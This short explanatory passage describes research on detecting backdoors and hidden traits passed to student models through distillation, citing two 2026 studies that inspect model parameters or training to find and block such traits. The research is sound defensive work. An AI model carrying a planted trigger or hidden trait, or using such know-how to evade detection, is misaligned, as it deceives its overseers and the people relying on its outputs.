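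A planted trigger could be almost any phrase, so testers can't try them all. Some newer methods examine the model or its training instead of its answers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) identified the hidden trait of nearly every student model from its parameters alone, including traits that didn't show in the images the model helped to generate. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that finds and blocks subliminal traits without harming performance on the intended task. Both studies worked with simple traits such as a favourite animal, which are easier to look for than a backdoor whose trigger and effect are both unknown.
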